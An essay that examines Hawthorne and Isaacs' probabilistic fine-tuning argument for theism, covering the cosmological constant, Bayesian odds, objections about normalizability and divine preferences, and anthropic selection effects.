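# Hawthorne and Isaacs' "Fine-Tuning Fine-Tuning" and observation selection effects

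## What does physics say about fine-tuning, and where do the probabilities come from?

The fine-tuning argument uses modern physics to argue for the existence of God. Its premise is that life could exist only if certain numbers in the laws of physics fell within very narrow ranges. Its proponents hold that this is far more likely to happen if someone designed the universe than if no one did. "Fine-Tuning Fine-Tuning", a chapter by the philosophers John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs in the 2018 collection *Knowledge, Belief, and God*, restates the argument in terms of probability. Their companion paper, "Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument" (2017), replies to popular and philosophical objections and contains much of their discussion of the physics.

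### Constants that no one can derive

The standard model of particle physics is the accepted theory of the elementary particles and of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. Its equations contain constants, which are numbers that fix quantities such as the strength of a force or the mass of a particle. According to an extract from the chapter that the University of Notre Dame has put online, there are roughly two dozen fundamental constants, all of them dimensionless, meaning that their values don't depend on the choice of units. The number we give for a person's height does depend on that choice. As Hawthorne and Isaacs point out, everyone is exactly one unit tall in some system of measurement, and nothing of interest follows. By contrast, if the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's were exactly one, that would be a deep fact, since the two particles would have the same mass.

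Physicists know the approximate values of these constants from measurement. No one can calculate them from the rest of the theory, partly by definition, since a constant that could be derived this way would not count as fundamental. In *A Reasonable Little Question* (2020), the cosmologist Luke Barnes counts 31 constants, 25 from particle physics and six from cosmology. He quotes Richard Feynman, who called the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism "a magic number that comes to us with no understanding".

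The equations of physics still make sense with different constants, so physicists can work out what a universe with those constants would be like. A value is life-permitting if a universe with that value could contain life, and such a universe is also called life-permitting. "Life" here means life of any kind. It has no generally accepted definition, but the usual answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry, is that most of the altered universes would have so little structure that the exact definition hardly matters. For instance, if the strong force were more than about 50% stronger, almost all the hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe.

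Researchers disagree about how general fine-tuning is. Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025), in *Cosmological fine-tuning*, treat it as something that has become clear in recent decades. But the physicist Fred Adams thinks the habitable range of constants is quite large, and Barnes's own calculation leaves out the strengths of electromagnetism and the strong force because their life-permitting ranges are not especially small. The argument rests on a few extreme cases, one of which matters most.

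### The cosmological constant

The cosmological constant is a term in Einstein's field equations that gives the energy density of empty space and helps determine how fast the universe expands. A large positive value would drive matter apart before it could form galaxies, and a large negative one would make the universe collapse. Physicists can express the constant as a fraction of the Planck density, the enormous density at which neither gravity nor quantum theory can be ignored. By Barnes's figures, a constant with a magnitude of only 10^-90 of the Planck density would drive matter apart or collapse the universe within a second, depending on its sign.

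The cosmological constant is much smaller than one would expect. Other constants contribute to its value, some positively and some negatively, and physicists can estimate the size of these contributions. Hawthorne and Isaacs put them on the order of 10^120 times the actual value. One would expect their sum to be about as large, but it is a small positive number, so the positive and negative totals must agree in roughly their first 120 digits.

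For comparison, they imagine that Bill and Melinda Gates start spending billions of dollars a year on islands and films, and that at the end of the year their accountant finds that the rise in their Microsoft stock has offset the spending almost exactly, leaving their net worth up by just under a dollar. To match the cosmological constant, this would have to happen about ten years in a row. The arithmetic is about right, since agreement to within a dollar in several billion has a probability between 10^-10 and 10^-9, and multiplying ten of those together gives a probability between 10^-100 and 10^-90.

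The figure of 10^120 measures how far the observed value of the cosmological constant lies below the expected one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this gap anywhere from 10^50 to 10^123, depending on the assumptions. The width of the life-permitting range is a separate quantity. Galaxies could still form if the constant were a few orders of magnitude larger than ours, and the limit loosens further if other features of the early universe vary too. So the life-permitting fraction is somewhat larger than one in 10^120, the figure the chapter gives as an illustration. A few powers of ten make little difference at this scale. If the gap were 10^50, the fraction would be about seventy powers of ten larger, which would matter more, but it would still be very small.

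### From a coincidence to evidence

A coincidence, however large, supports nothing until there is a rival account of it. Suppose that a man in a robe had told the Gateses he was casting a spell to make their accounts balance. Hawthorne and Isaacs would sooner believe that he was a wizard than that the match was chance, and would much sooner believe that he was running a scam than that he was a wizard. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why. In its odds form it reads:

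posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for two hypotheses H1 and H2 and evidence E,

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2).

The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

A simple example comes from a lecture at the University of Notre Dame. A jar holds either 10 numbered balls or 1,000, and you think the two equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. You draw a ball at random and it is number 3. The likelihood of drawing that ball is 1/10 from the small jar and 1/1,000 from the large one, a ratio of 100 to 1. The posterior odds are therefore 100 to 1 for the small jar, or a probability of about 99%. If someone now offers to pay you $50 if the jar is the large one, and you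 must pay $1 if it is the small one, you should refuse, because you would lose about 50 cents on average.

The wizard and the scam would both make the balanced accounts likely, so the choice between them depends on their prior odds, which favor the scam because swindlers are more common than wizards. Each hypothesis makes the balanced accounts at least a billion times more likely than pure chance does, which is enough to outweigh a very low prior. The chapter's core argument compares theism (T), the hypothesis that one or more deities designed the universe, with atheism (A), its denial, in the same way. The argument requires the likelihood of life-permitting constants under atheism to be tiny.

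### The infinite range

Some critics deny that this likelihood exists. Logically, the cosmological constant could be any real number, and a ratio of masses could be any positive number. If we know nothing about such a quantity, it is natural to adopt a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to ranges of equal width, but no uniform distribution exists over an infinite range. If we divide the number line into intervals one unit long and give each the same probability, the total is zero if that probability is zero and infinite if it is greater than zero, whereas probabilities must add up to one. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup made this objection in the journal *Mind* in 2001, and concluded that in such a space one cannot meaningfully represent one sort of universe as more probable than another.

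Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, point out that any finite interval has probability zero when set against the whole number line. Life-permitting universes then look impossible rather than improbable, which suggests that something has gone wrong. The narrowness of the range also stops mattering, because an interval reaching 10^10 units to either side of the actual value has probability zero too. Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, reports the same point from McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup, who argue that a constant that must lie between 1.000 and 1.001 is no better evidence than one that must lie between 0.001 and 10,000,000. Pruss accepts this consequence and defends "coarse-tuning" as a respectable argument. Bayes' theorem raises a further difficulty, because calculating a posterior probability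 requires dividing by the probability of the evidence, and the result is undefined if that probability is zero.

One might instead consider a smaller range. John Leslie, a leading defender of the fine-tuning argument, compared this to a bullet hitting the only fly in a large empty area of a wall, which suggests a marksman even if flies cover the more distant parts. Colyvan and colleagues reply that one then has to say how large the local area is. If "possible" means consistent with the physical constants as we find them, only the actual values are possible and their probability is one. If it means logically possible, the range is infinite. Any range in between looks so hand-picked that, they remark, the choice of range itself "needs to be fine tuned".

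### Expectations that are not uniform

Hawthorne and Isaacs answer that nobody in physics reasons from a uniform distribution in the first place. They reject such reasoning over finite ranges too, and the mass ratio shows why. Which way up one writes it, proton over electron or electron over proton, is a convention. Yet a uniform distribution over the ratio is not uniform over its inverse. Take a ratio known to lie between 1 and 3. If it is uniform, the chance that it is below 2 is one half. The inverse lies between 1/3 and 1, and the ratio is below 2 exactly when the inverse is above 1/2, which takes up three quarters of the inverse's range. So the same state of ignorance yields a half or three quarters, according to which particle one happened to write on top. (The proton is made of quarks, and its mass is not on Barnes's list of fundamental constants, but a ratio of two quark masses would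 do just as well.)

They add an example to show that the absurd results come from the distribution, not from fine-tuning. Suppose you thought every possible width of fish equally likely, with no upper limit, and your equipment could catch any fish less than a mile wide. You would then assign zero probability to a fish being that narrow, so a single catch would be overwhelming evidence that God had supplied a suitable fish.

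Physicists base their expectation about the cosmological constant on the sizes of the contributions to it. They use dimensional analysis within effective field theory, the standard method for describing physics at one energy scale without knowing everything about higher ones. Hawthorne and Isaacs admit that they only "kind of know" what this analysis involves. Climenhaga (2019), in *Can We Know God?*, a review of recent work in religious epistemology, knew of no earlier philosophy article that had recognised how physicists calculate this constant.

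The worry about dividing by zero can also be answered. Instruments have limited precision, so we only ever learn that a constant lies in some small band, and a band can have a probability above zero. Even for exact values, we can compare limits. An expert who always hits the bullseye and an amateur who hits the dartboard at random each have zero chance of hitting a given point in the bullseye, but the expert is more likely to hit any small region around it.

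This answers the objection as the critics first stated it, but knowing how large the contributions to the cosmological constant are does not settle which probability distribution is right. If their sum could fall anywhere from -10^120 to 10^120, in units of the constant's actual value, and the probability is spread evenly, the chance of landing within one unit of zero is 10^-120. A broad bell curve gives roughly the same answer. A distribution with a spike at zero gives a far higher chance, and we should expect a spike if some undiscovered principle makes the contributions cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that naturalness, the criterion that leads physicists to expect a large value, does not dictate a specific distribution, although its defenders can argue that every distribution that respects it will make life-friendly conditions very improbable.

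Hawthorne and Isaacs complain that both sets of critics dismiss non-uniform probabilities quickly. That seems a little unfair to Colyvan and colleagues, who grant that the laws of physics might supply a distribution and call this version of the argument a better candidate than the standard ones. They still have a good reason for doubt. If a distribution makes what we observe extremely improbable, that is a reason to suspect the distribution, and the evidence may favour another that gives the life-permitting range more probability. In terms of odds, the hypothesis that we have the wrong distribution is one more rival to chance, with its own prior probability, rather like the scam in the story of the robed man. Hawthorne and Isaacs leave the fuller defence of their probabilities to *The Foundations of Fine-Tuning*, a book with Aron Wall that was still a manuscript in 2017.

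### Barnes's finite ranges

Barnes addresses the problem more directly and arrives at a number. He starts from the idea that a constant exists only as part of a theory, so the theory can limit its range. The standard models cannot describe a single particle with the Planck mass, because it would become its own black hole. He therefore limits masses to between zero and the Planck mass, and the cosmological constant to between minus and plus the Planck density. Within these limits he uses a flat distribution. For pure numbers with no upper limit, he uses a distribution that peaks around 1 and falls off smoothly, with half the probability on either side of 1, because physicists generally expect such numbers to be of order 1.

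The likelihood of a life-permitting cosmological constant is then no more than 10^-90. This is larger than the chapter's figure because Barnes counts every value as life-permitting unless it leads to one of the one-second catastrophes. The Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass, contributes a factor of 10^-33. The electron and the two lightest quarks contribute 10^-13, roughly the product of three upper limits of a few parts in 100,000 each. Multiplying the three factors gives less than 10^-136. Without the electron and quark parameters, which are pure numbers, the figure is still 10^-123.

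So Barnes relies on flat distributions over finite ranges, which Hawthorne and Isaacs decline to endorse, and he is open to the objection about inverses. For the Higgs field, he makes the distribution flat in the square of the relevant constant. If he had made it flat in the constant itself, the probability would have been about 3 × 10^-17 instead of 10^-33, which is vastly larger but still tiny. A distribution flat in the logarithm, which treats every power of ten alike, would weaken the argument far more. Barnes excludes it because zero is a possible value, and a logarithmic distribution that reaches down to zero again fails to add up to one. The Planck limits also mark where current theories stop working, and the possible values need not stop there. Barnes agrees, but says he is asking only what we should expect given current theories.

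His best defence is that physicists need such distributions. To test a theory that contains an unknown constant, they have to take a weighted average of the probability of the data over the constant's possible values. If the infinite-range objection succeeded, it would rule out these calculations too. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, similarly argues that the difficulty affects much of cosmology and statistical mechanics, and that it is better seen as an open problem in probability theory than as a reason to drop the subject. Neither argument shows that 10^-136, or 10^-120, is the right number.

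The anthropic objection is a different kind of doubt, about how the evidence reached us. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because the observer could have seen only some of the possible outcomes. In a telephone survey, for example, everyone who is asked whether they own a telephone will say yes. According to this objection, our observation of a life-permitting universe is no more informative than the survey's result.

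## How does the core argument work, and does it depend on knowing what God would want?

The anthropic objection is a reason to throw out a piece of evidence, so it helps to know first how much that evidence would prove if we kept it. The chapter works this out under three suppositions, which it calls the package (K):

- Only a minute fraction of the possible values of the cosmological constant permits life, by any measure that physicists would respect.
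- Quasi-theism is false. That is, nothing close to a deity, such as a designer that is not quite an agent, is responsible for the universe.
- There is only one universe.

In the University of Notre Dame extracts, Hawthorne and Isaacs write that they are "not claiming that we know" the package is true. They suppose it to see what would follow. The suppositions about quasi-theism and other universes remove the main alternatives that could make life likely without a deity. Within the package, atheism therefore means one universe, no designer of any kind, and a constant whose value is a matter of chance.

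### The calculation

Let L be the fact that life exists. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | K and L) / P(A | K and L) = P(T) / P(A) × P(K and L | T) / P(K and L | A).

The last term is the probability, if there is no deity, that the package is true and life exists. It equals P(K | A) × P(L | K and A). The first factor can't be more than 1, and the second is the life-permitting fraction, about 10^-120 by the chapter's figure. So the term is at most about 10^-120, however likely an atheist thinks the package is.

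Now choose numbers that are hard on theism. Say that its prior probability is one in a million, and that even if God exists there is only a one-in-a-million chance that he would make a single universe and bring about life in it through laws like ours. The posterior odds of theism to atheism are then at least

10^-6 × 10^-6 / 10^-120 = 10^108 to 1.

Blocking the conclusion requires the product of the two theistic numbers to be below 10^-120. If one of them stays at one in a million, the other must be below 10^-114. If they are equal, each must be below 10^-60. Barnes's more cautious figure of 10^-90 for the cosmological constant would lower the odds to 10^78 to 1 and raise the 10^-114 threshold to 10^-84, which changes little.

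The chapter calls priors low enough to cancel the evidence "dismissive". According to Climenhaga, it argues that someone with such a prior must think theism less likely than correctly guessing an atom drawn at random from the known universe. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so the comparison, if anything, understates how low the prior must be. A probability below 10^-114 is like that of guessing the atom and then winning a million-to-one lottery six times in a row. An atheist might answer that the idea of God is incoherent, which would make the prior zero. But they would have to be more certain of this than anyone should be of any philosophical claim.

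The calculation doesn't require that everything have an explanation. Hawthorne and Isaacs imagine finding fallen leaves that spell out Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem "Spring and Fall". It may be acceptable to say of the leaves "that's just the way it is", but a friend is far more likely than the wind to have arranged them. The inference needs only that comparison.

The calculation applies the physicists' fraction to atheism but not to theism. Hans Halvorson, who has a chapter in the same collection, objects that the laws of physics fix the chance of a life-permitting universe whether or not God set the laws. If one in every hundred universes that the laws allow is life-permitting, the likelihood is 1/100 on both hypotheses and the evidence favours neither. Hawthorne and Isaacs reply, as Climenhaga describes it, that any measure a physicist would respect assumes that nothing supernatural is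 happening. Climenhaga agrees with them, and I think a comparison with cards supports their reply, since the odds for a well-shuffled deck don't apply to the hands a cheat deals.

### Gaps and past failures

Many people distrust the fine-tuning argument because it resembles older arguments for a designer. Before Darwin, the adaptations of living things looked like good evidence for one. Darwin then gave a natural explanation, and critics expect fine-tuning to get one too. A related complaint is that the argument relies on a "god of the gaps", a deity believers invoke wherever science has no answer yet.

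A gap in scientific explanation is, on its own, poor evidence for God. One of Hawthorne and Isaacs' examples is the holes in Swiss cheese. In 1917 William Clark set out the traditional theory that bacteria made the holes by releasing carbon dioxide. Then, over about fifteen years, the holes became scarcer, which undermined the theory and left them unexplained. The cause turned out to be microscopic particles of hay, which had become less common as cheesemakers worked more cleanly. Before this was discovered, no one had reason to suspect God, since there was every reason to expect an ordinary cause. The defence of the fine-tuning argument is that physics gives us reason to think an ordinary cause of fine-tuning is very unlikely.

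In response to the record of failed arguments, Hawthorne and Isaacs doubt that an argument belongs to only one group. Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence by logic alone, can be grouped with other ontological arguments, which have a poor record, or with Gödel's other logical arguments, whose record is among the best.

Hawthorne and Isaacs also test objections by imagining that we discovered the opening of the Gospel of John written inside every atom. They write that it would be "outlandish" to remain calm on the grounds that a naturalistic explanation would soon arrive. If an objection would dismiss even this evidence, something is wrong with the objection. They use the same test against the complaint that theism is not a scientific hypothesis.

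The test shows that neither the record of failures nor the charge of gap-filling can rule out a design argument in advance. The record still matters, because a long run of natural explanations is a reason to expect some undiscovered principle that keeps the cosmological constant small, and so to doubt the package. This doubt matters a great deal outside the package. Suppose that, given atheism, there is a 1% chance of a principle that makes a life-permitting value nearly certain. Life then has a likelihood of about 1% given atheism, so its existence can favour theism by a factor of at most about 100, compared with 10^114 in the calculation above.

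Moon (2019), in a review of *Knowledge, Belief, and God*, found it fun to watch Hawthorne and Isaacs "swat away objection after objection". That seems right for the popular objections, but doubts about what a deity would want are harder to answer.

### The God of Tungsten

The constants that permit life also permit rocks, stars and tungsten. One could therefore run the same argument, with equally impressive numbers, for a god who wanted only tungsten. This raises the question of why we should conclude that the designer wanted life.

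Hawthorne and Isaacs reply that this depends on the prior probabilities. Suppose that a life-loving god has a prior of 10^-6 and a tungsten-loving god a prior of 10^-12, that either would be certain to get what it wants, and that life and tungsten need the same constants. The evidence then multiplies each god's odds relative to atheism by 10^120, which makes them 10^114 to 1 for the life-loving god and 10^108 to 1 for the tungsten-loving god. The first is still a million times more probable than the second. Since the evidence doesn't change their odds relative to each other, any reason for thinking one more probable has to come from somewhere else.

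If a god who wanted tungsten existed, theism in the chapter's sense would still be true. So if the tungsten-loving god is just as plausible as the life-loving one, that counts against most religions but doesn't support atheism. The possibility of gods who want rocks or quasars even adds to the probability of life under theism, as long as those things need much the same constants as life does.

The argument is in trouble if God might want something incompatible with life, such as a universe containing exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the life-permitting range. If there are enough such possibilities, and we have no reason to think any of them less likely than a wish for life, then P(K and L | T) could be as tiny as the probability of K and L given atheism. In the extreme case, God picks a universe at random, and life is as improbable as it would be by chance.

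### Manson's objection and Donahue's reply

Neil Manson, in "How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics" (2020), objects that nobody has justified even low numbers like the one-in-a-million chance of God's choosing life, so offering them is not generous to sceptics. Proponents must give some reason to think that the probability of a life-permitting universe, if God exists, isn't extraordinarily low as well. Manson argues that God's mind would be so unlike ours that we can't judge what he would be likely to create, or whether he would create anything. He also points to the many options open to an omnipotent being, who could make minds without bodies, or keep living things alive by miracle in a universe whose laws are hostile to them.

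"Fine-Tuning Fine-Tuning" replies briefly that "any sort of ordinary uncertainty about divine sensibilities" gives God far more than one chance in 10^120 of creating a fine-tuned world. The remark comes from its answer to a different worry, about whether God would choose laws that need fine-tuning. In *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, Donahue (2024) quotes the remark and defends the fine-tuning argument, but thinks that the remark is an assertion and that Manson is right to ask for more support. Your chance of winning a lottery is tiny, but that doesn't imply that the chance would be higher if God existed, unless God has some special interest in your winning.

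Three royal flushes in a row in a poker game are suspicious only because we know what cheats want. Any particular three mediocre hands are just as improbable, but they don't make anyone suspect the dealer.

We also can't avoid the problem by comparing atheism with "a God who wants life exists". That hypothesis predicts life very well, but its prior is P(God exists) × P(God wants life | God exists), and we still can't justify a number for the second factor.

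Barnes tries to set a lower bound on the probability that a designer would want life by counting possible reasons for making a universe. If a designer has *n* possible reasons, and wanting life is one of them, its probability is at least 1/*n*, and *n* is surely much smaller than 10^136. Donahue replies that there are infinitely many possible reasons, because every set of constants is "fine-tuned" for something, if only for a universe with exactly 10^80 neutrons (an example he takes from Philip Goff). So we need a reason to treat life differently from a particular number of neutrons.

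Donahue, following Michael Rota, argues that a designer might want to create life because life has objective value. We can see why a designer might think it worthwhile to create living, thinking beings, but we see no comparable reason to create three iron atoms. That is enough to make it non-negligibly probable that a designer would want life. People who don't believe in objective value can also accept the argument, provided they aren't certain that it doesn't exist. If the chance that objective values exist is one in a billion, and the chance that a designer would then act on them by making life is also one in a billion, the product is 10^-18, which is still 96 powers of ten above the threshold of 10^-114.

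One objection is that the universe contains so much suffering that its total value may be negative, in which case a good designer would not have created it. Donahue answers that nobody can add up the value of the whole universe. That seems true, but if we can't tell whether the universe is good overall, we should also be less confident that a good designer would want it. I don't see how this could lower our confidence to 10^-114.

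Another objection is that a cosmic mind might have strange tastes. Donahue asks us to imagine finding the first thousand digits of π in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. We would infer an intelligence without worrying that it might have no interest in mathematics. He admits that it is hard to say exactly where the objection goes wrong, and the comparison is imperfect because a string of digits looks like a message in a way that a life-permitting constant doesn't.

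God might prefer a kind of life that needs no fine-tuning. Neil Sinhababu suggests that God could have chosen different laws connecting mind and matter, so that two electrons could have minds and fall in love. Donahue proposes taking the actual laws connecting mind and matter as given, because atheism does no better at predicting them. Similarly, a fingerprint on the gun is evidence against a murder defendant even if neither side can explain why it is at that exact spot. The chapter has a simpler answer, which Climenhaga reports. Suppose it is 80% probable that God, if he made life, would make it non-physical. That still leaves a 20% probability of physical life, and the resulting factor of five is negligible compared with 10^120.

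### Does an inscrutable probability defeat the argument?

A sceptic may still maintain that we can say nothing about P(K and L | T). Formal epistemologists sometimes represent this state of mind by a range of probabilities (an "unsharp" probability) instead of a single number (a "sharp" one). In *Knowledge, belief, and God*, Benton, Hawthorne and Rabinowitz (2018) list sections of the chapter on both a "sharp" and an "unsharp" alternative to its view of theistic likelihoods.

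If the range runs from 0 to 1, then with a prior of one in a million the posterior odds could be anywhere between 0 and 10^114 to 1, and we have learned nothing. So complete inscrutability defeats the argument. It would also defeat the argument from the Gospel inside every atom, because someone who can say nothing about God's preferences can't say that he is likely to write in atoms. Manson replies that one can be sceptical about some of God's preferences without being sceptical about all of them. That is fair, but then the sceptic can't rely on the general claim that God's mind is too unlike ours, and has to explain why a wish to create life is so much more obscure than a wish to be known. As Donahue points out, passing this test removes the sceptic's reasons for calling the number inscrutable but doesn't show that the number is high enough.

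The argument works even if the probability that God would want life is far below 1 and we can only place it within a wide range. If the range ran from 10^-50 to 1, the odds would still be at least 10^64 to 1 in favour of theism. To resist the argument, a sceptic has to extend the range below 10^-114, which means taking seriously the idea that a wish for life is one option among more than 10^114, with nothing to distinguish it. I find this hard to believe, because life does seem to differ from a count of neutrons in a way that a mind might care about. So the argument depends on knowing only a little about what God would want.

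### Hawthorne's earlier doubts

Hawthorne was once much less impressed by fine-tuning. His earlier paper *Religious Knowledge* illustrates the appeal of fine-tuning with two buckets of pills. Every pill in the benevolent bucket puts you to sleep for a week, after which you wake up refreshed. The risky bucket has a few pills like that, but the rest leave you unconscious forever. You take a pill without knowing which bucket it came from. If you wake up, you have excellent reason to think it came from the benevolent one.

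The example works because its two buckets seem equally likely at the start. To show what happens otherwise, Hawthorne imagines a being whose main ambition is a universe with large orange vegetables. Suppose you think it 50% likely that such vegetables exist, and give the being one chance in two hundred billion. Finding a pumpkin is evidence for the being and should double its probability, but one in a hundred billion is still too low to justify believing in it.

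Hawthorne objected that fine-tuning enthusiasts call fine-tuning evidence for a designer and stop there, ignoring the priors. He asked us to imagine a mind outside the universe that understands how life depends on the constants but doesn't yet know their values. The mind assigns some probability to life-permitting constants, and Hawthorne asked how much of that probability comes from the possibility of a designer who wants conscious life. He allowed that someone who honestly thinks most of it does may rationally end up confident of a designer. But in his experience few reflective people thought so, even among the religious.

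The chapter answers this doubt as long as we stay within the package. The pumpkin could only double the probability because large orange vegetables were quite likely anyway, whereas life is very unlikely if the package is true and there is no deity. If a life-loving designer has the same low prior as the vegetable enthusiast, one in two hundred billion, and would be sure to succeed, then life-permitting constants raise the odds in its favour to about 5 × 10^108 to 1. Almost all the probability of such constants comes from the designer, since chance contributes only 10^-120.

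Without the package, the earlier doubt returns, because the mind outside the universe might think that life-permitting constants are fairly likely for some other reason, such as a great many universes or an undiscovered law. A designer might then account for only a small share of their probability. Hawthorne seems to accept this. In *Philosophy, physics, and the implications of an unlikely universe*, a later Templeton Foundation profile of his work, he says that the truth probably lies between those who find fine-tuning overwhelming and those who find it useless. Fine-tuning may rule out the kind of atheism on which there is a single universe and no further explanation, but he cautions against taking it to favour theism over every other kind.

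## Does it matter that we could not have observed a lifeless universe?

If the anthropic objection is right, life-permitting constants don't favour theism by a factor of 10^114, or by any factor at all. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, puts the objection in terms of likelihoods. Nobody can observe anything without being alive, so he treats our existence as background when he compares the two hypotheses. Let O be the fact that we exist and are looking. Then

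P(L | T and O) = P(L | A and O) = 1.

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Sober reaches this result without relying on the worry about infinite ranges. According to *Does probability refute evolution?*, a post on the Peaceful Science forum, he rejects that worry in *The Design Argument* (2018) but still dismisses the fine-tuning argument because of the selection effect.

### The net and the firing squad

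Some evidence does work the way Sober describes. In an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, you haul up a hundred fish with a net that catches only fish longer than ten inches. Perhaps every fish in the lake is that long, or perhaps only half are. The net would have brought up only long fish in either case, so you can't learn from their length which is true.

In John Leslie's firing squad case, a row of expert marksmen fires at you from close range and every shot misses. You couldn't have observed your own death, just as the fisherman couldn't have caught a small fish, but you would still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

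Suppose that the prior odds of a plot to spare you are 1 to 999, that a plot would certainly succeed, and that an honest squad misses by accident once in a million executions. The posterior odds are

1/999 × 1 / 10^-6 ≈ 1,000 to 1

in favour of a plot. If you follow Sober's recipe and treat your survival as background, both likelihoods become 1, the odds remain 1 to 999, and you conclude that you almost certainly survived by accident.

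Counting cases shows that a survivor should infer a plot. In a billion such executions, there would be a million plots, each saving one prisoner, and about 999 accidental survivors among the other 999 million. A survivor who infers a plot would therefore be right about 99.9% of the time, even though no survivor could have observed anything but survival.

Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2005 that Sober is mistaken about what belongs in the background knowledge. The prisoner should take into account that if he observes anything after the shots, he will be alive. But that is true whether or not there was a plot, and it leaves open whether he will observe anything. His new evidence is that he does observe something, which is far more likely if there was a plot.

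A modified version of the net example shows the same thing. Suppose one cast scoops up a single fish at random, and any small fish slips through the mesh. You are sure to catch something in a lake where every fish is large, but the net almost always comes up empty in a lake where only one fish in a million is. If you do catch a fish, its length is still uninformative, but the catch itself favours the lake where every fish is large by a million to one. The original example left this out because it assumed a catch.

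Survival can sometimes be treated as background knowledge, but the prior odds must then already take it into account, and those odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a plot. Sober compares only likelihoods, not prior probabilities, so any fact he moves into the background drops out of the comparison.

Sober defends his view by pointing out that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could wonder whether he would survive, whereas nobody was alive before the constants had their values. This difference in timing is real, but it doesn't seem to matter. Suppose the squad fired at your mother years before your conception and missed. You were never waiting to see what would happen, and if the marksmen had hit her, you would never have existed. When you learn the story, you should still think a plot about a thousand times more likely than an accident, and the count of cases is the same as it was for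 the prisoner.

Hawthorne and Isaacs give a shorter counterexample in their companion paper. You can learn that something exists, but you could not have learned that nothing exists. Yet the existence of something is "devastating evidence" against the hypothesis that nothing exists. So evidence is not always worthless when we could not have observed the alternative. Sober might answer that logic, rather than likelihoods, refutes the hypothesis here, but the firing squad example supports the same conclusion with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

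### Taking life as given

The argument can also concede that life is background. People always knew that life existed, and it seems odd to present so old a fact as a discovery. What physicists found out is that the laws are stringent (S), meaning that they permit life only if their constants fall within a very small range. The question is then whether this discovery favours theism among people who already know that there is life. It does if

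P(S | T and L) > P(S | A and L).

According to Climenhaga, Hawthorne and Isaacs present the argument this way in both the chapter and the companion paper.

The total effect of the two facts doesn't depend on which of them comes first. By the chain rule of probability, the factor by which L and S together multiply the odds of theism is

P(S | T) / P(S | A) × P(L | T and S) / P(L | A and S),

and it is also

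P(L | T) / P(L | A) × P(S | T and L) / P(S | A and L).

Two cases show how the weight can move from one fact to the other. For simplicity, lax (non-stringent) laws make life certain in both cases. Under stringent laws and no deity, life has a probability of 10^-120. A deity is certain to make life and is equally likely to use stringent or lax laws. If there is no deity, stringent laws have a probability of one half in the first case and are certain in the second. The table shows how much each fact multiplies the odds of theism to atheism.

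| | Stringent laws have probability 1/2 on atheism | Stringent laws are certain on atheism |
|---|---|---|
| Life first: effect of L | 2 | 10^120 |
| Then effect of S | 5 × 10^119 | 1/2 |
| Laws first: effect of S | 1 | 1/2 |
| Then effect of L | 10^120 | 10^120 |
| Total | 10^120 | 5 × 10^119 |

If atheism leaves open whether the laws are lax or stringent, life by itself only doubles the odds of theism, because an undesigned universe with lax laws would have produced life anyway. Almost all the support for theism comes from learning that the laws are stringent. This fits a note in the companion paper, where Hawthorne and Isaacs call the mere existence of life "a bit of evidence for theism" and say that physics supplies much more.

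If atheism guarantees stringent laws, discovering that the laws are stringent can't support theism. Here the discovery halves the odds of theism, because a deity might have used lax laws. If a deity were also certain to use stringent laws, the discovery would leave the odds unchanged. All the evidence for theism would then come from the existence of life, because anyone who had thought the matter through would have known before the discovery that an undesigned universe was very unlikely to contain life.

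### A slip in the chapter

Hawthorne and Isaacs overlook this possibility in one passage. They call P(S | A and L) "staggeringly small" because stringent laws without a deity hardly ever produce life, while lax laws produce it far more readily. They conclude that most godless worlds with life must have lax laws. Climenhaga objects that they confuse the probability of stringent laws given life with the probability of life given stringent laws, which is the 10^-120 figure. If lax laws are impossible, every godless world with life has stringent laws, however few such worlds there are.

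He is right about the logic, but his point only slightly weakens the chapter's claim. If atheism gives lax laws a prior probability of q, and lax laws make life certain, then P(S | A and L) is roughly 10^-120 / q, as long as q is much larger than 10^-120. Even if q is one in a million, the result is only 10^-114. The claim fails only for someone who is almost perfectly certain that an undesigned universe would have stringent laws, and for that person life itself is the overwhelming evidence. The problem doesn't affect the core calculation, because that calculation takes the package and life together.

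There is still a practical reason to start with the laws. As Climenhaga points out, we can in principle use physics to calculate how probable life is given stringent laws and no deity, but not how probable stringent laws are given life and no deity. The second probability depends on how likely lax laws were to begin with, which no theory specifies.

Climenhaga traces the choice of order to two views of probability. If probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, it is natural to take facts in the order people learned them, which puts life first. If they are objective degrees of support between propositions, it is more natural to follow the order of explanation, which puts the laws first because they limit what can happen and so help to explain what does. Climenhaga prefers the second view. The total is the same either way, so his preference affects only how well we can justify the numbers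 that go into it.

### Would a designer choose stringent laws?

Weisberg rejects Sober's objection but raises his own in a 2010 paper. He allows that life may be evidence for a designer, but says that the discovery of stringent laws adds nothing to that evidence. If we know that a designer wanted life and made it, he argues, we have no reason to expect stringent laws, since lax ones would have served just as well.

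The philosopher Roger White replied in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011) that Weisberg had already granted enough to make stringency relevant. According to Dorst and Dorst in *Splitting the (In)Difference*, White's premise is that stringent laws, considered before we take life into account, are not evidence against a designer. Life multiplies the odds of a designer by an enormous factor under stringent laws but barely changes them under lax laws. So if the odds start no lower under stringent laws than under lax ones, they end up far higher once we take life into account.

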